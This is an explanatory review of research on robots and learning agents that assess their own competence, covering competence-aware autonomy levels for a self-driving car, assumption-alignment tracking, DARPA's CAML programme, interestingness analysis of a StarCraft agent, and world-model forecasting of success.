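*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that decides how much human help to use for each action. The main example is a car with a human driver on board. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst developed the method with partners including a carmakers' research laboratory.

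The car is behind a parked truck on a narrow road. To pass, it has to enter the oncoming lane, which it cannot see from behind the truck. It can stop, edge out for a better view, or go. For each action, it also picks one of four levels of autonomy.

| Level | The person's part | Possible feedback | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Drives the car | None | The result of the person's driving |
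| 1, verified | Approves or refuses the action beforehand | Approval or refusal | The car acts if the person approves, and otherwise stays where it is |
| 2, supervised | Watches, ready to take over | Override or none | The car acts unless the person takes over |
| 3, unsupervised | Nothing required | None | The car acts alone |

A competence-aware system combines three models. The first is a Markov decision process with costs instead of rewards, where the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The second, the autonomy model, lists which levels of autonomy the car may use for each action in each state. The third, the feedback model, gives the probability that the person will approve, refuse or override an action. The designers supply the first two models, and the car learns the feedback probabilities and where the person steers it after taking over. Each approval, refusal or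 override is a labelled example, so the person does no extra work to train the system.

The planner chooses actions and levels together, and adds a penalty for the person's time to the penalty for the journey. The car may therefore take a longer road if the shorter one would need too much help.

### An obstructed road, worked through

Suppose the car may use only levels 0 and 1 to pass the truck. The costs below come from the group's later navigation experiment: 1 for the manoeuvre, 10 if the person drives, 2 for asking, and a further 3 if the person refuses. To keep the example small, assume that an approved pass always succeeds and that the car hands over after a refusal. If the person approves with probability p, the expected costs are

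hand over at once: 1 + 10 = 11

ask first: 1 + 2 + (1 − p)(3 + 11) = 17 − 14p.

Asking has a lower expected cost than handing over when p, the probability that the person approves, is above 3/7, or about 0.43. A new car with no data assumes p = 0.5, which gives asking an expected cost of 10, so it asks. If it learns that the person approves nine times in ten, the expected cost of asking falls to 4.4. If the person approves only one time in ten, the expected cost rises to 15.6 and the car hands over without asking.

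Under supervision, the cost would be 1 + 1 + 10q, where q is the chance of an override. At q = 0.1 this is 3, less than the 4.4 for asking for approval, but the car does not yet have permission to use level 2 here. Under a rule that Basich and colleagues call *gated exploration*, it must ask the person before it tries a new level. If the person overrode half the time, the cost of supervised driving would be 7, and the lower level of autonomy, at which the car asks for approval, would be better.

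### Competence as the cheapest level

For an action a in state s, the competence of the system is

χ(s, a) = argminₗ q*(s, (a, l); λ_H).

Here λ_H is the true distribution of the person's feedback, and q* is the expected total cost if the car takes the action at level l and behaves optimally afterwards. Competence in this sense is a level of autonomy rather than the probability of meeting a standard. The car could determine this level exactly if it could perfectly predict the person's feedback.

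In the fuller journal version, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, prove that the system will in the long run choose this level in every state, on certain conditions:

- the person's feedback follows a fixed distribution;
- the system keeps receiving feedback on every action in every state;
- it follows gated exploration, and stops exploring once further feedback is worth almost nothing;
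- a chain of neighbouring levels leads from the starting levels to the right one, and the person would allow every level in the chain.

With enough feedback, the estimated probabilities approach the true ones, so the planner can compare the costs of the levels correctly. The proof doesn't limit how long this takes, so a state that the car meets once a year could keep the wrong level for decades.

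Gated exploration also provides a safety guarantee. If the person would allow the initial levels, the system will never use a level that the person would forbid. Level 0 also matters, because a car that could only ask for approval would stay behind the truck forever if the person always refused.

### Results in simulation

The 2020 paper tested the method on a simulated campus robot that had to cross roads and open doors. The doors were blue, green or red, but the colours meant different things in different buildings, so the robot needed feedback to learn which doors it was allowed to open. When it repeated a single delivery, it requested approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150, it did 87.5% of them unsupervised and left the other 12.5% to the person. It reached the right level of autonomy in nearly all the states on its route after about 275 feedback signals.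 With random deliveries across the campus, it took about 450 episodes and 375 signals to reach the right level in nearly all states.

In the obstructed-road task, the car had to ask for approval before it entered the oncoming lane. Once there, it could only drive under supervision or hand over control, because stopping to wait for an answer would be dangerous. It chose the right level in almost 90% of states after fewer than 60 signals. It had rarely or never visited the rest. *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020) reports that the expected cost in the driving task fell from about 25 to about 10 over some 30 episodes. The summary also mentions an early test on a real prototype vehicle but gives no figures for it.

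The journal version added a navigation task on a map of the area around Amherst. Basich and colleagues simulated four people who differed in *consistency*, the probability of giving the correct signal. Three had fixed consistencies of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, while the fourth started at 0.6 and gained 0.1 per episode. After fewer than 40 signals on a fixed route, the car performed much better than one that always drove under supervision. It also learned to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians and blocked views would have required a lot of help.

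With all four people, the system learned the right level in every state it could reach, though it needed roughly twice as many signals from the person with a consistency of 0.8 as from those with 0.9 or 1.0. The person whose consistency improved over time taught it about as well as those last two. Basich and colleagues take this as evidence that a person's poor initial understanding does little harm. But this simulated person became perfectly consistent after only four episodes, which is faster than most real drivers would learn the limits of a new car.

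### When the person is wrong or merely cautious

Real people may intervene because they are nervous or in a hurry, even when the car would have managed. Basich and colleagues accept this and define competence as a property of the human and the robot together, so that a system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. This definition is useful because people notice hazards that the robot cannot, such as black ice on a pavement, and the system can respect their judgement without understanding the reason.

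The group expects mistaken feedback to become less of a problem as people watch the car and respond more consistently, provided that its abilities don't change. They also suggest a training phase and standard criteria for intervening. This addresses random or early mistakes but not lasting bias. A driver who consistently takes over near cyclists will teach the car to hand over control near them, however well it can drive past them. A driver who trusts the car too much is more dangerous, since the system will converge just as reliably on too much autonomy. The safety property has the same weakness, because it keeps the car within the person's limits, whether or not those limits are safe.

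The method is therefore good for deciding when a particular car should involve a particular driver. A dispatcher who wants to know what the car can do would need a separate measure based on outcomes.

### Feedback that seems random

Feedback can also look random because the robot's model leaves out something the person can see. For example, a robot that can push doors open but not pull them will receive approval at some doors and refusal at others. These answers are correct, but they will seem inconsistent if the robot's model doesn't distinguish push doors from pull doors.

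Override records from two safety drivers in a real prototype car suggest this is a practical problem. One feature in the car's model had a correlation of 0.29 with one type of override by the first driver and −0.04 with the same type by the second. Basich and colleagues write that no correlation exceeded 0.4 in size, although their table contains values of −0.41 and −0.55 for the second driver. Even with these two values, no single feature explains the overrides well, and a model of one driver would not fit the other.

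Their remedy, *iterative state space refinement*, treats unpredictable feedback as a sign of a missing feature:

1. The system looks for states with enough data in which, for some action, no feedback signal has a high predicted probability.
2. It picks one of these states and searches the features that it records but does not yet use for those that best separate the signals.
3. It trains a new feedback model with each candidate on part of the data and compares the models on the rest.
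4. If the best candidate passes a validation check, the system adds it to the state description.

Suppose the driver overrides the car half the time when it waits behind the truck. The driver may be reacting to pressure from traffic behind, which the model leaves out because that traffic doesn't affect the manoeuvre. If the system splits the state by whether another car is waiting behind, it might find an override rate of 90% with such a car and 10% without. It can then predict the driver's response in both cases.

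Basich and colleagues prove that this process eventually leaves no unpredictable states, as long as the robot records every feature that the person uses. A robot with no rear-facing sensor, for example, can't discover the pressure from behind. They also assume that the person knows the robot well enough to stop any action it cannot perform, so refinement helps the robot predict the person's judgement but does not test whether that judgement is correct.

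### Checking the assumptions behind the software

A group at Brigham Young University developed *assumption-alignment tracking*, which starts from possible causes of failure, whereas a competence-aware system does not need to know why a person intervened. In *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022) argue that every decision-making algorithm rests on assumptions, and that a robot becomes less predictable when those assumptions fail. Tracking these assumptions is close to assessing the model-validity factor that FaMSeC left open, but it covers sensors and motors as well as the planner's model.

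Their first robot is a simulated vehicle that has to reach a charger within a time limit, guided by an overhead camera. One program draws a map from the camera image, another plans a path, and a third drives the wheels. The mapping program assumes, among other things, that the image is up to date and that only the charger is red. The planner assumes that nothing moves except the robot. The driving program assumes that the robot goes straight when commanded to.

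The designers list such assumptions and, for nearly all of them, write an *alignment checker*, a small test that runs throughout the task. They also record the robot's average speed and the share of the distance it has covered. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) call these measures *progress checkers* in the fuller account, *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*.

### From broken assumptions to a prediction

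A single failed check may be noise, so the robot smooths each alignment checker's results over time:

fₜ = 0.3 fₜ₋₁ + 0.7 vₜ,

where vₜ is the latest result. The smoothed values and the progress measures together describe the robot's present situation as a list of numbers.

The robot then estimates how long the rest of the task would take if all its assumptions held. For the vehicle, this is 4 seconds for each straight segment of the planned path, plus 1.2 times the path's length divided by the vehicle's top speed. To correct this estimate, the robot looks up the moments in past runs when its list of numbers was most similar. For each of those moments, it knows the ratio η between the time that the robot actually still needed and the time it had estimated. The predicted total time is

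elapsed time + estimated remaining time × η.

Suppose the vehicle has driven for 40 seconds and its remaining path has five segments with a total length of 100 metres. At a top speed of 5 metres per second, the estimate for the remaining path is 20 + 24 = 44 seconds. Three similar past moments have ratios of 1, 1.5 and 3, which give predicted total times of 84, 106 and 172 seconds. More similar moments get more weight, in this case 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the limit is 150 seconds, only the first two times fall within it, so the robot reports a success probability of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, or 80%.

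This step also addresses the objection that a broken assumption does not always cause failure. Designers do not have to judge how serious each violation is, because past runs show what usually followed. In one trial with a real robot arm, a slight change in lighting set off several checkers. Similar cases in the training data had succeeded, so the predicted chance of success stayed high, and the arm finished in just under a minute.

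### Three robots and their results

Cao and colleagues tested the method on the vehicle, on a simulated robot in a grid maze, and on a real Sawyer arm that had to arrange nine blocks on a table within 300 seconds.

For the vehicle, they ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes and varied the camera's noise and distortion and the wheels' speed and drift. In every maze, runs with more violations per unit of time took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. These correlations are strong, but some correlation is expected because one of the checkers tests whether the robot is approaching its goal at the expected rate.

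Prediction is a better test. The vehicle learned from two of the mazes and made its predictions in the other two. The grid robot learned from worlds in which at most one part of its model was wrong and was tested where two parts were wrong. The arm had 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and the experimenters altered the camera settings in two thirds of each set. They scored the forecasts by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 means the forecasts are no better than guessing.

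For all three robots, the area was high by halfway through the allowed time. It became high much earlier for the vehicle and the arm because their cameras saw the whole scene, while the grid robot sensed only its immediate surroundings. Early in a run, the alignment checkers were far more informative than the progress checkers, especially for the vehicle and the arm.

The area under the curve measures only how well the forecasts rank runs. If a robot halved every probability it reported, the area would stay the same, but the probabilities would be badly wrong. Cao and colleagues also show that successful runs received higher average forecasts than failed ones, but this does not test calibration either.

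They also changed the conditions during some runs. When camera noise like that seen in training began after 60 seconds, forecasts from the alignment checkers dropped immediately, while those from the progress checkers took much longer to drop because the robot had started so well. In another test, severe wheel damage made the vehicle drive in circles. The checkers detected the violated assumptions, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time because it had never experienced such severe drift.

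In response to this failure, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment, which estimates whether the first prediction is correct. One of the four inputs to this second assessment is the average distance between the current situation and the nearest training examples. A large distance is a reason to distrust the prediction, but it does not show what the correct prediction would be.

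### Too many assumptions to list

Nobody can list every assumption behind a robot's software, and checking the listed ones takes a lot of code. The vehicle's self-assessment took more than 2,700 lines, compared with about 1,100 for its decision-making programs.

Cao and colleagues reply that a partial list can be enough because one fault often sets off several checkers. Sensor noise can make the wheels appear faulty too, for example. In the vehicle task, every subset of checkers they tried could separate successes from failures well once 10% of the mission was complete. The sensor checkers alone gave a good balance between effort and accuracy. But they had tampered with the camera in every combination of faults, so the test favoured sensor checkers, and they warn against choosing the same subset for other robots.

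Progress checkers provide a second defence. In one trial, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it. The checker meant to detect movement in the surroundings did not work properly, and the training data contained nothing similar, so forecasts based only on the alignment checkers predicted success. Forecasts that used progress measures reflected the problem within 30 to 40 seconds. Progress checkers can therefore reveal an unlisted fault, but only after it has begun to impair the robot's performance.

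### Asking about unfamiliar places

Neither method so far deals directly with a robot that enters a place where it has no record. In *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (2020), Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx of the Dutch research organisation TNO handle this case by having the robot ask a person. Their example is a wheeled robot that searches a building for people.

A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers that describes the surroundings. The robot finds the most similar place in its memory, at distance D, and computes

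P(known) = exp(−D²/S²).

Burghouts and colleagues set the constant S using a large public collection of photographs of places, so that a typical photograph has a P(known) of 0.5 when compared with its nearest neighbour in the collection, for example a park compared with a forest. P(known) falls to about 0.06 at twice that typical distance and rises to about 0.84 at half of it.

If P(known) is below a chosen threshold, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and stores the answer with the image. Otherwise, it reuses the answer for the most similar place and reports a score from −1 (certainly incompetent) to 1 (certainly competent).

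They illustrated the method on recorded images of a robot's drive through an office building. In the first corridor, the robot asked for feedback, and a person confirmed that it was detecting people well. It applied this answer to the other corridors without asking again. In a laboratory, it asked a second time and learned that it was not competent there, because chairs and desks hid people. On a second run of the route, it recognised both kinds of room and asked nothing.

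The paper gives no error rates, and a second drive along the same route is an easy test of generalisation. The person's judgement is less of a problem here than in the driving case, since anyone can see whether the robot has missed someone in a room. But the robot relies on the single most similar image, so one wrong answer affects its assessment of every similar-looking place. Places that look alike may also differ in difficulty. For example, a corridor at night or full of visitors could still resemble the one where the robot did well.

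A second variant starts from general statements, such as "not competent in nature environments", and combines visual similarity with similarity in word meaning. A park looks somewhat like a forest, and "forest" is close in meaning to "nature", so the robot would estimate about a 0.5 probability that it is incompetent in a park. The robot can then ask fewer questions, provided that someone already knows where it fails.

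### What a policy learned end to end would need

In a policy learned end to end, one neural network turns camera images directly into actions. The TNO method is the easiest to attach to such a policy because it treats the robot's software as a black box and needs only images and answers. But it describes scenes too coarsely. Whether a robot arm can pick up a mug may depend on which way the handle points, which hardly changes how the kitchen looks. The method would need a description that captures the details that affect the policy's performance, and records of actual successes and failures instead of one verdict for a whole room.

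Assumption-alignment tracking is harder to apply to an end-to-end policy, which has no separate map or planned path to check. Many of the policy's assumptions are only implicit in its training data. Engineers could still test the camera, the lighting and the motors, but they would also need an automatic measure of how far the present situation is from the training data. They would need a new way to estimate the remaining time too, such as using the average duration of past successes. This estimate could be rough, since the method corrects it from experience.

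A competence-aware system would require the most additional structure because its planner uses a finite list of states with known transition probabilities and costs, which an end-to-end policy does not provide. Engineers could place a conventional planner above the network and treat each learned skill, such as passing a parked truck, as one action. The system could then learn when people allow that skill, but it would need a compact description of the situations that affect their decision, since no two camera images are identical.

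Basich suggests that when a robot's software changes, the affected states should return to a more cautious level until new feedback arrives. But retraining a neural network for one situation can change the robot's behaviour in many others, so engineers may not know which states to reset.

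## DARPA's programme and reading competency from a deep RL agent's behaviour (2019–2022)

In January 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme. Its aim was to make machine learning systems assess their own competency. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) describes the problem as a lack of real-time feedback. An autonomous system's competency may change when the weather or the light changes, but its human partners receive no warning.

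The announcement gives the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy in these conditions and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second has 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts. More attempts make a percentage more reliable, but the second car is still the better choice here. If it made one mistake in about 100 attempts, its true error rate is probably below 6%, compared with about 10% for the first car. The rider would have more reason to doubt the 99% figure if those attempts took place in lighter rain.

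The solicitation followed in February. In DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, the agency argues that learning systems and their surroundings have become so complex that end users can no longer realistically rely on conventional testing. It divides the work into four technical areas:

- *Experiences:* the system discovers the conditions in which it operates and keeps a memory of them.
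- *Task strategies:* the system sorts its behaviour into general patterns and identifies what controls them. For a self-driving car, one such rule could be "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly."
- *Competency statements:* the system combines its experiences and strategies into an assessment that people can understand.
- *Demonstrations:* the teams show the technology on military platforms.

DARPA planned three years of research and a fourth year of demonstrations. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)* lists contracts from autumn 2019 worth a total of $20.9 million, with Raytheon BBN ($6 million), Teledyne Scientific & Imaging ($5.4 million), BAE Systems ($4.9 million) and SRI International ($4.7 million). Charles River Analytics also had a CAML project. *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* (UT Austin,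 2020) lists the company's partners as UT Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Basich and colleagues developed competence-aware systems.

### Announced aims and public results

BAE Systems delivered the first version of its MindfuL software in July 2020. According to the company's announcement, *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020), this version had a basic ability to detect when a machine learning system enters an environment it was not trained for. A sample competency statement in the announcement reports 80% accuracy over 100 attempts in rain and recommends manual override. These figures illustrate what the programme was supposed to produce and are not test results. The company promised demonstrations in simulation and on prototype hardware later that year.

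Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes an experiment in MiniGrid, a simple grid world for testing agents. The trained agent kept well clear of obstacles on slippery surfaces and took the shortest path on normal ones. The team could infer these strategies from the agent's behaviour alone. The team planned to test next in a vehicle simulator and then on an outdoor robot. The company gives no success rates for any of these stages.

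DARPA's programme page, *CAML*, now marks the programme as complete but gives no results. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, also listed the programme without results in its own *CAML* (2023). There appears to be no public evaluation comparing the teams or public report of the planned demonstrations on military platforms. Most of the available evidence comes from the teams' own papers, which rely on games and simulators.

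### Five measures from two networks

SRI's team developed a method called *interestingness analysis*, which analyses runs that have already taken place and so, unlike FaMSeC, needs no forecasts of complete runs. In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) run a trained agent many times and read numbers from its neural networks at every step. They then look for patterns and unusual moments that a person might want to investigate.

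The agent has a policy network, which gives a probability for each possible action, and a value network, which estimates the future reward V(s). The researchers use these networks and the rewards to calculate five measures, each on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Calculation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2V′ − 1, where V′ is V rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | To show how near the agent is to its goal |
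| Confidence | 1 − 2J, where J is the evenness of the action probabilities | To find moments when the agent may need guidance or more training |
| Goal conduciveness | x/√(1 + x²), where x is 100 times the change in V′ per step | To show how fast the agent is moving towards or away from its goal |
| Incongruity | r + γV(present state) − V(previous state), divided by the range of rewards | To detect events that differ from the value network's predictions |
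| Riskiness | 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest action probabilities | To find moments when a wrong action could do great harm |

The evenness J is the entropy of the action probabilities divided by its maximum:

J = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)/log n, for n possible actions.

If an agent gives each of its four actions a probability of 25%, J is 1 and Confidence is −1. If it gives two of them 50% each, Confidence is 0. If it gives one action 97% and the other three 1% each, Confidence is about 0.76.

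Confidence therefore measures how decisive the policy is, not how good its decisions are. A badly trained network can assign 97% probability to a terrible move. Value has a similar weakness because the rescaling uses the lowest and highest values from the agent's own test runs, so even an agent that never completes its task gets a Value of 1 when its value is highest.

Riskiness is the least convincing of the five. Sequeira and colleagues would ideally calculate it as the difference in value between the best and worst actions, but their learning algorithm does not estimate a value for each action. They instead measure how strongly the policy prefers one action, which contains no information about how bad a mistake would be. They expected the result to resemble Confidence, and it does.

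### Sorting a thousand battles

The test environment was a combat task in the strategy video game StarCraft II. The agent commands a Blue force at the bottom of a map and has to destroy a command centre at the top. Obstacles may block any of the three lanes between them. Red troops guard other buildings in the side lanes, and the agent usually receives reinforcements if it defeats the guards. It gets tanks at a factory and aircraft at a starport. Aircraft can fly over the obstacles and meet no anti-aircraft defence when they attack the command centre. The starting troops, the obstacles and the number of enemies vary at random.

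In 1,000 runs, the agent destroyed the command centre 36% of the time, lost all its units 25% of the time and ran out of time in the remaining 39%. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) explain in *IxDRL* that the team deliberately kept its agents below optimal performance so there would be weaknesses to find. The agent gives separate orders to four types of unit, so Confidence and Riskiness each have four values and an average. The other three measures bring the total to 13 numbers per step.

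Sequeira and colleagues compared runs using *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses two sequences in time until their similar parts line up, so two runs with the same pattern count as similar even if one is slower. A clustering algorithm then merged the most similar runs into larger and larger groups, using only the 13 interestingness measures. The best division by a standard measure of separation had eight clusters, but one contained a single run, so the researchers analysed the second-best division, which had seven.

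The runs divided first by whether the agent started with Marines or Marauders, two kinds of infantry. This table gives the main events in each cluster and the average of two of the measures.

| Main events | Value | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marauders attack the command centre or a side building, but fail or die | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Marauders win tanks, then wander around | −0.71 | −0.37 |
| Marines attack an exposed command centre, or die attacking a side building | −0.39 | 0.31 |
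| Marines win tanks, then die attacking the other side building while the tanks wander | −0.69 | −0.26 |
| Marines destroy both side buildings and win tanks, then wander around | −0.65 | −0.25 |
| Marines win aircraft, which destroy the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| The same, but all the Marines die (three runs) | 0.00 | 0.72 |

The three clusters with tanks show that the agent had learned how to win tanks but not what to do with them, a weakness not visible in the overall success rate. Value and Confidence were both low in these runs.

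The measures separate success from failure less well. One cluster combines attacks on an exposed command centre with fatal attacks on side buildings, yet its average Confidence is almost as high as in the main cluster where the aircraft win. Average Incongruity stays within 0.01 of zero in every cluster, including those where the agent does badly. A run can evidently go wrong without sustained errors in the value network's predictions, so an alarm based on such errors could miss it.

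### Which parts of the situation matter

To find out what drives each interestingness measure, Sequeira and colleagues described every step by 529 features, such as distances, the health of each force and the agent's current orders, and trained sets of decision trees to predict the measures from them. They then applied *SHAP*, a method based on Shapley values from game theory, which divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. For example, if the trees predict a Confidence of 0.7 on average but 0.1 at one step, SHAP might attribute −0.4 of the difference to the direction in which the aircraft are flying and −0.2 to nearby enemies.

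Over all the test data, Value depended most on the distance to the command centre, the health of both forces and whether the agent was attacking the centre, which is reassuring but unsurprising. The group learned more from analysing single moments. In one run, Confidence in the use of aircraft was high until about step 85, when it dropped suddenly. The replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from the command centre while Blue's units were attacking Red Marauders. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the aircraft had to rescue the ground troops. They suggest changing the reward so that ground troops avoid combat whenever the agent has aircraft.

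SHAP explains the predictions of the decision trees, not the agent's own networks, so a feature may get credit only because it tends to occur with the real cause. The trees predicted Goal conduciveness and Incongruity poorly, and the group excluded both from this analysis. The trees predicted most of the other measures well, but the test was fairly easy because the group chose individual test steps at random, and the trees had usually trained on almost identical steps from the same run.

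### Two further environments

The IxDRL toolkit of 2023 adds separate measures for uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to ignorance. *Stochasticity* estimates the first, called aleatoric uncertainty, using algorithms that learn a distribution of possible outcomes instead of an average. *Familiarity* estimates the second, called epistemic uncertainty, from several independently trained models that predict the next state. Familiarity is 1 minus twice the average distance between their predictions, so it equals 1 when the predictions are identical. The team could not calculate either measure for the StarCraft agent because it had neither kind of model.

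In Breakout, a video game in which the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, Sequeira and Gervasio sorted 1,000 runs into five clusters. The average scores were between 12 and 37 in three clusters and were 318 and 359 in the other two, although the clustering algorithm had no access to the scores. Breakout therefore provides clearer evidence than the combat task that the measures can reflect performance. But all 70 runs in the highest-scoring cluster had the same score and length, so they are probably one strategy repeated 70 times. By the standard measure of separation, 14 clusters would have been better than five, but the team chose five partly because they were easier to present.

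The results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, show why Confidence should not be interpreted as competency. The robot performed very well, yet its average Confidence was −0.8, far lower than that of the StarCraft agent, which usually failed. The formula for continuous movements differs somewhat, but the main reason seems to be the task itself. Confidence in moving the foot joint peaked as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect and indecision therefore does no harm.

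### Linking conditions to errors

BAE's researchers started from the robot's surroundings instead of its behaviour. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes an experiment in which a neural network estimates the distance from a simulated car to obstacles. The car must take evasive action if an obstacle is within 8 metres. The team generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. The network handles perception and is not a deep RL agent, though Planer and Sierchio expect the approach to extend to deep RL.

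A second program learns which conditions affect the network. It uses a *hierarchical Dirichlet process*, a statistical method that represents each item as a mixture of topics and infers the number of topics from the data. The program's training data include the network's errors and its "strategies" (groups of similar activation patterns inside the network), which steers it towards conditions that affect competency. Other models then predict the likely error and strategy from the conditions. If the network uses a strategy in darkness that occurred only in sunshine in the program's training data, the distance estimate is suspect.

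The operator sets a requirement, for example that the car must detect 99% of obstacles in time when it is sunny. Suppose an obstacle is 6 metres away and the network's estimates are normally distributed around the true distance. With a standard deviation of 0.8 metres in sunshine, the chance of an estimate beyond 8 metres is about 0.6%, which meets the requirement. If the standard deviation rises to 2 metres in the dark, the chance is about 16%, and the program should suggest an alternative to the operator or to the car's own software. Planer and Sierchio write that the program suggests an alternative when the likelihood of failure exceeds 99%. This is probably a slip, since a failure rate above 1% already breaks the requirement.

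MindfuL can also raise an alert when conditions are unfamiliar. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020) explains that it compares the present environment with its memory by *relative entropy*:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ can stand for the share of topic i in the present environment and qᵢ for its share in memory. If the memory is 60% sunshine, 30% dusk and 10% rain, a day with shares of 50%, 35% and 15% has a relative entropy of about 0.02, while a day with 10%, 20% and 70% has about 1.1. A damaged sensor can make familiar surroundings look new, so the measure is also useful for detecting faults, but the alert alone may not show whether the camera or the weather caused it.

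For the second year of CAML, Planer and Sierchio report that the system identified over 95% of the conditions that affect competency and predicted the correct strategy in 90% of trials. "Fidelity", based on the Brier score, was 80% with a few broad conditions and 99% with the full set. They do not explain how they convert the Brier score into a percentage, and the result is hard to judge without the network's own success rate. They also measured the network's competency on its training images, where networks usually make fewer errors than on new ones.

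### No probability of success on the next task

None of the interestingness measures is a probability of success. Suppose a commander is about to send the StarCraft agent into a new battle with Marines and a starport on the map. The clusters show that such battles have gone well when the agent captured the starport, but nobody knows beforehand whether it will. The commander could count how often the agent won from similar starting positions, but would need enough past runs for each combination of troops, buildings and obstacles. The experts who set confidence values by hand in 2015 had much the same problem.

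BAE's method produces probabilities, but only for single distance estimates. A car that judges each obstacle correctly 99% of the time has only about a 61% chance of judging 50 in a row correctly, if the errors are independent. Errors are rarely independent, because one stretch of dark road can affect many estimates. To forecast a whole drive, the system would also have to predict which conditions the car will meet. The CAML-funded work on learned world models tried to address this.

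Analysis after the fact is more useful for deciding what to train next. A designer who sees the tank clusters could start practice runs with tanks already on the map, so the agent spends more time on what it does badly. Low Familiarity can also show where the agent needs more experience. Sequeira and Gervasio intend their toolkit for designers who are experts in reinforcement learning, and they did not test it on users. In an earlier study with video clips, they found that using a variety of interestingness measures helped people understand what an agent could and could not do.

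They were also exploring alerts for non-technical operators during a task, which is possible because the measures need no data from later steps. For Value and Goal conduciveness, such a system would have to set the limits of the scale from earlier runs, and a situation outside those limits would itself be a reason to alert the operator.

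## Forecasting success with learned world models (2022–2023)

FaMSeC forecasts success by simulating complete runs, which requires an explicit model of the world. Acharya and colleagues used CAML funding to train a neural network that supplies such a model for agents that lack one.

Their *world model* predicts the sequence of states that will follow from a starting state and a sequence of actions. It is probabilistic, so the same inputs can produce a different prediction each time.

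### Running the task inside the model

The method has five steps:

1. Engineers let the robot act at random, record its states and actions, and train the world model on these runs.
2. Before a task, the robot makes one real observation, s₀.
3. The policy chooses an action, and the world model samples the next state. The policy then responds to this sampled state, and so on until the task ends or time runs out.
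4. The program repeats the simulated run many times from the same s₀.
5. It checks each run against the user's criterion. The share of runs that meet it is the forecast probability of success.

Training the model on random actions covers a wide range of situations and does not tie it to one task, so engineers can combine it with any policy. But random movements rarely resemble skilled ones, so a good policy may reach states that the training data hardly covers.

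The policy in the experiments was a planner. At each step, it generated many possible action sequences, used a separate neural network to predict their results, and carried out the first action of the sequence with the highest reward. A trained policy network could replace the planner, but the experiments did not include one.

### Why one-step models fail over long runs

A simpler world model predicts only the next state, usually as a normal distribution, from the current state and action. To forecast further ahead, it uses each prediction as the input for the next, so small errors accumulate. A normal distribution also has only one peak. If a robot arm might hit a ball or just miss it, the real outcomes form two clusters, and the model puts too much probability on the empty space between them.

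The lack of memory can also make a one-step model underestimate how much outcomes vary. Suppose half of all arms are weak and push a ball 0.5 cm per step, while the rest are strong and push it 1 cm. An arm's strength stays the same throughout a run, but the model cannot observe it. After 100 steps, the ball has moved either 50 or 100 cm. The model in effect draws a new strength at every step, so the differences average out and nearly all its forecasts fall between 70 and 80 cm. If the target is 90 cm away, the real chance of reaching it is 50%, but the model's estimate is almost zero.

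Acharya and colleagues used a *recurrent variational autoencoder* (recurrent VAE), which adds memory and a sampled latent variable. The memory is a list of numbers, h, that summarises the run so far:

hₜ = f(sₜ, aₜ, zₜ, hₜ₋₁).

If the first few simulated pushes are short, the model can continue the run as if the arm were weak. At each step, the model draws a set of random numbers, called the latent variable z, and a decoder network turns z and the memory into the next state. The decoder can reshape simple random numbers into a complicated distribution, such as one with separate peaks for a hit and a miss.

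Training minimises the following loss, summed over all steps t of the recorded runs:

L = Σₜ { −E[log p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀…sₜ, a₀…aₜ, zₜ)] + β · KL[q(zₜ | s₀…sₜ, a₀…aₜ) ‖ p(zₜ)] }

- The first term is the *reconstruction loss*. It is large when the decoder gives a low probability to the state that actually came next. E is an average over likely values of z.
- The distribution q comes from the encoder, a second network that reads the recorded run and proposes values of z.
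- The prior p(zₜ) is a fixed, simple distribution.
- KL is the relative entropy between q and the prior, the same measure that MindfuL uses to compare environments. It keeps the encoder's proposals close to the prior. This matters because the model drops the encoder when it forecasts and draws z from the prior instead.
- The weight β rises from 0 to more than 1 during training. If the KL term dominates too early, the decoder can learn to ignore z, and the forecasts lose their variety.

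### Results on CartPole and Pusher

Acharya and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and the state consists of four numbers. In Pusher, a two-jointed arm must push a ball to a target while keeping its speed low, and the state consists of twelve numbers.

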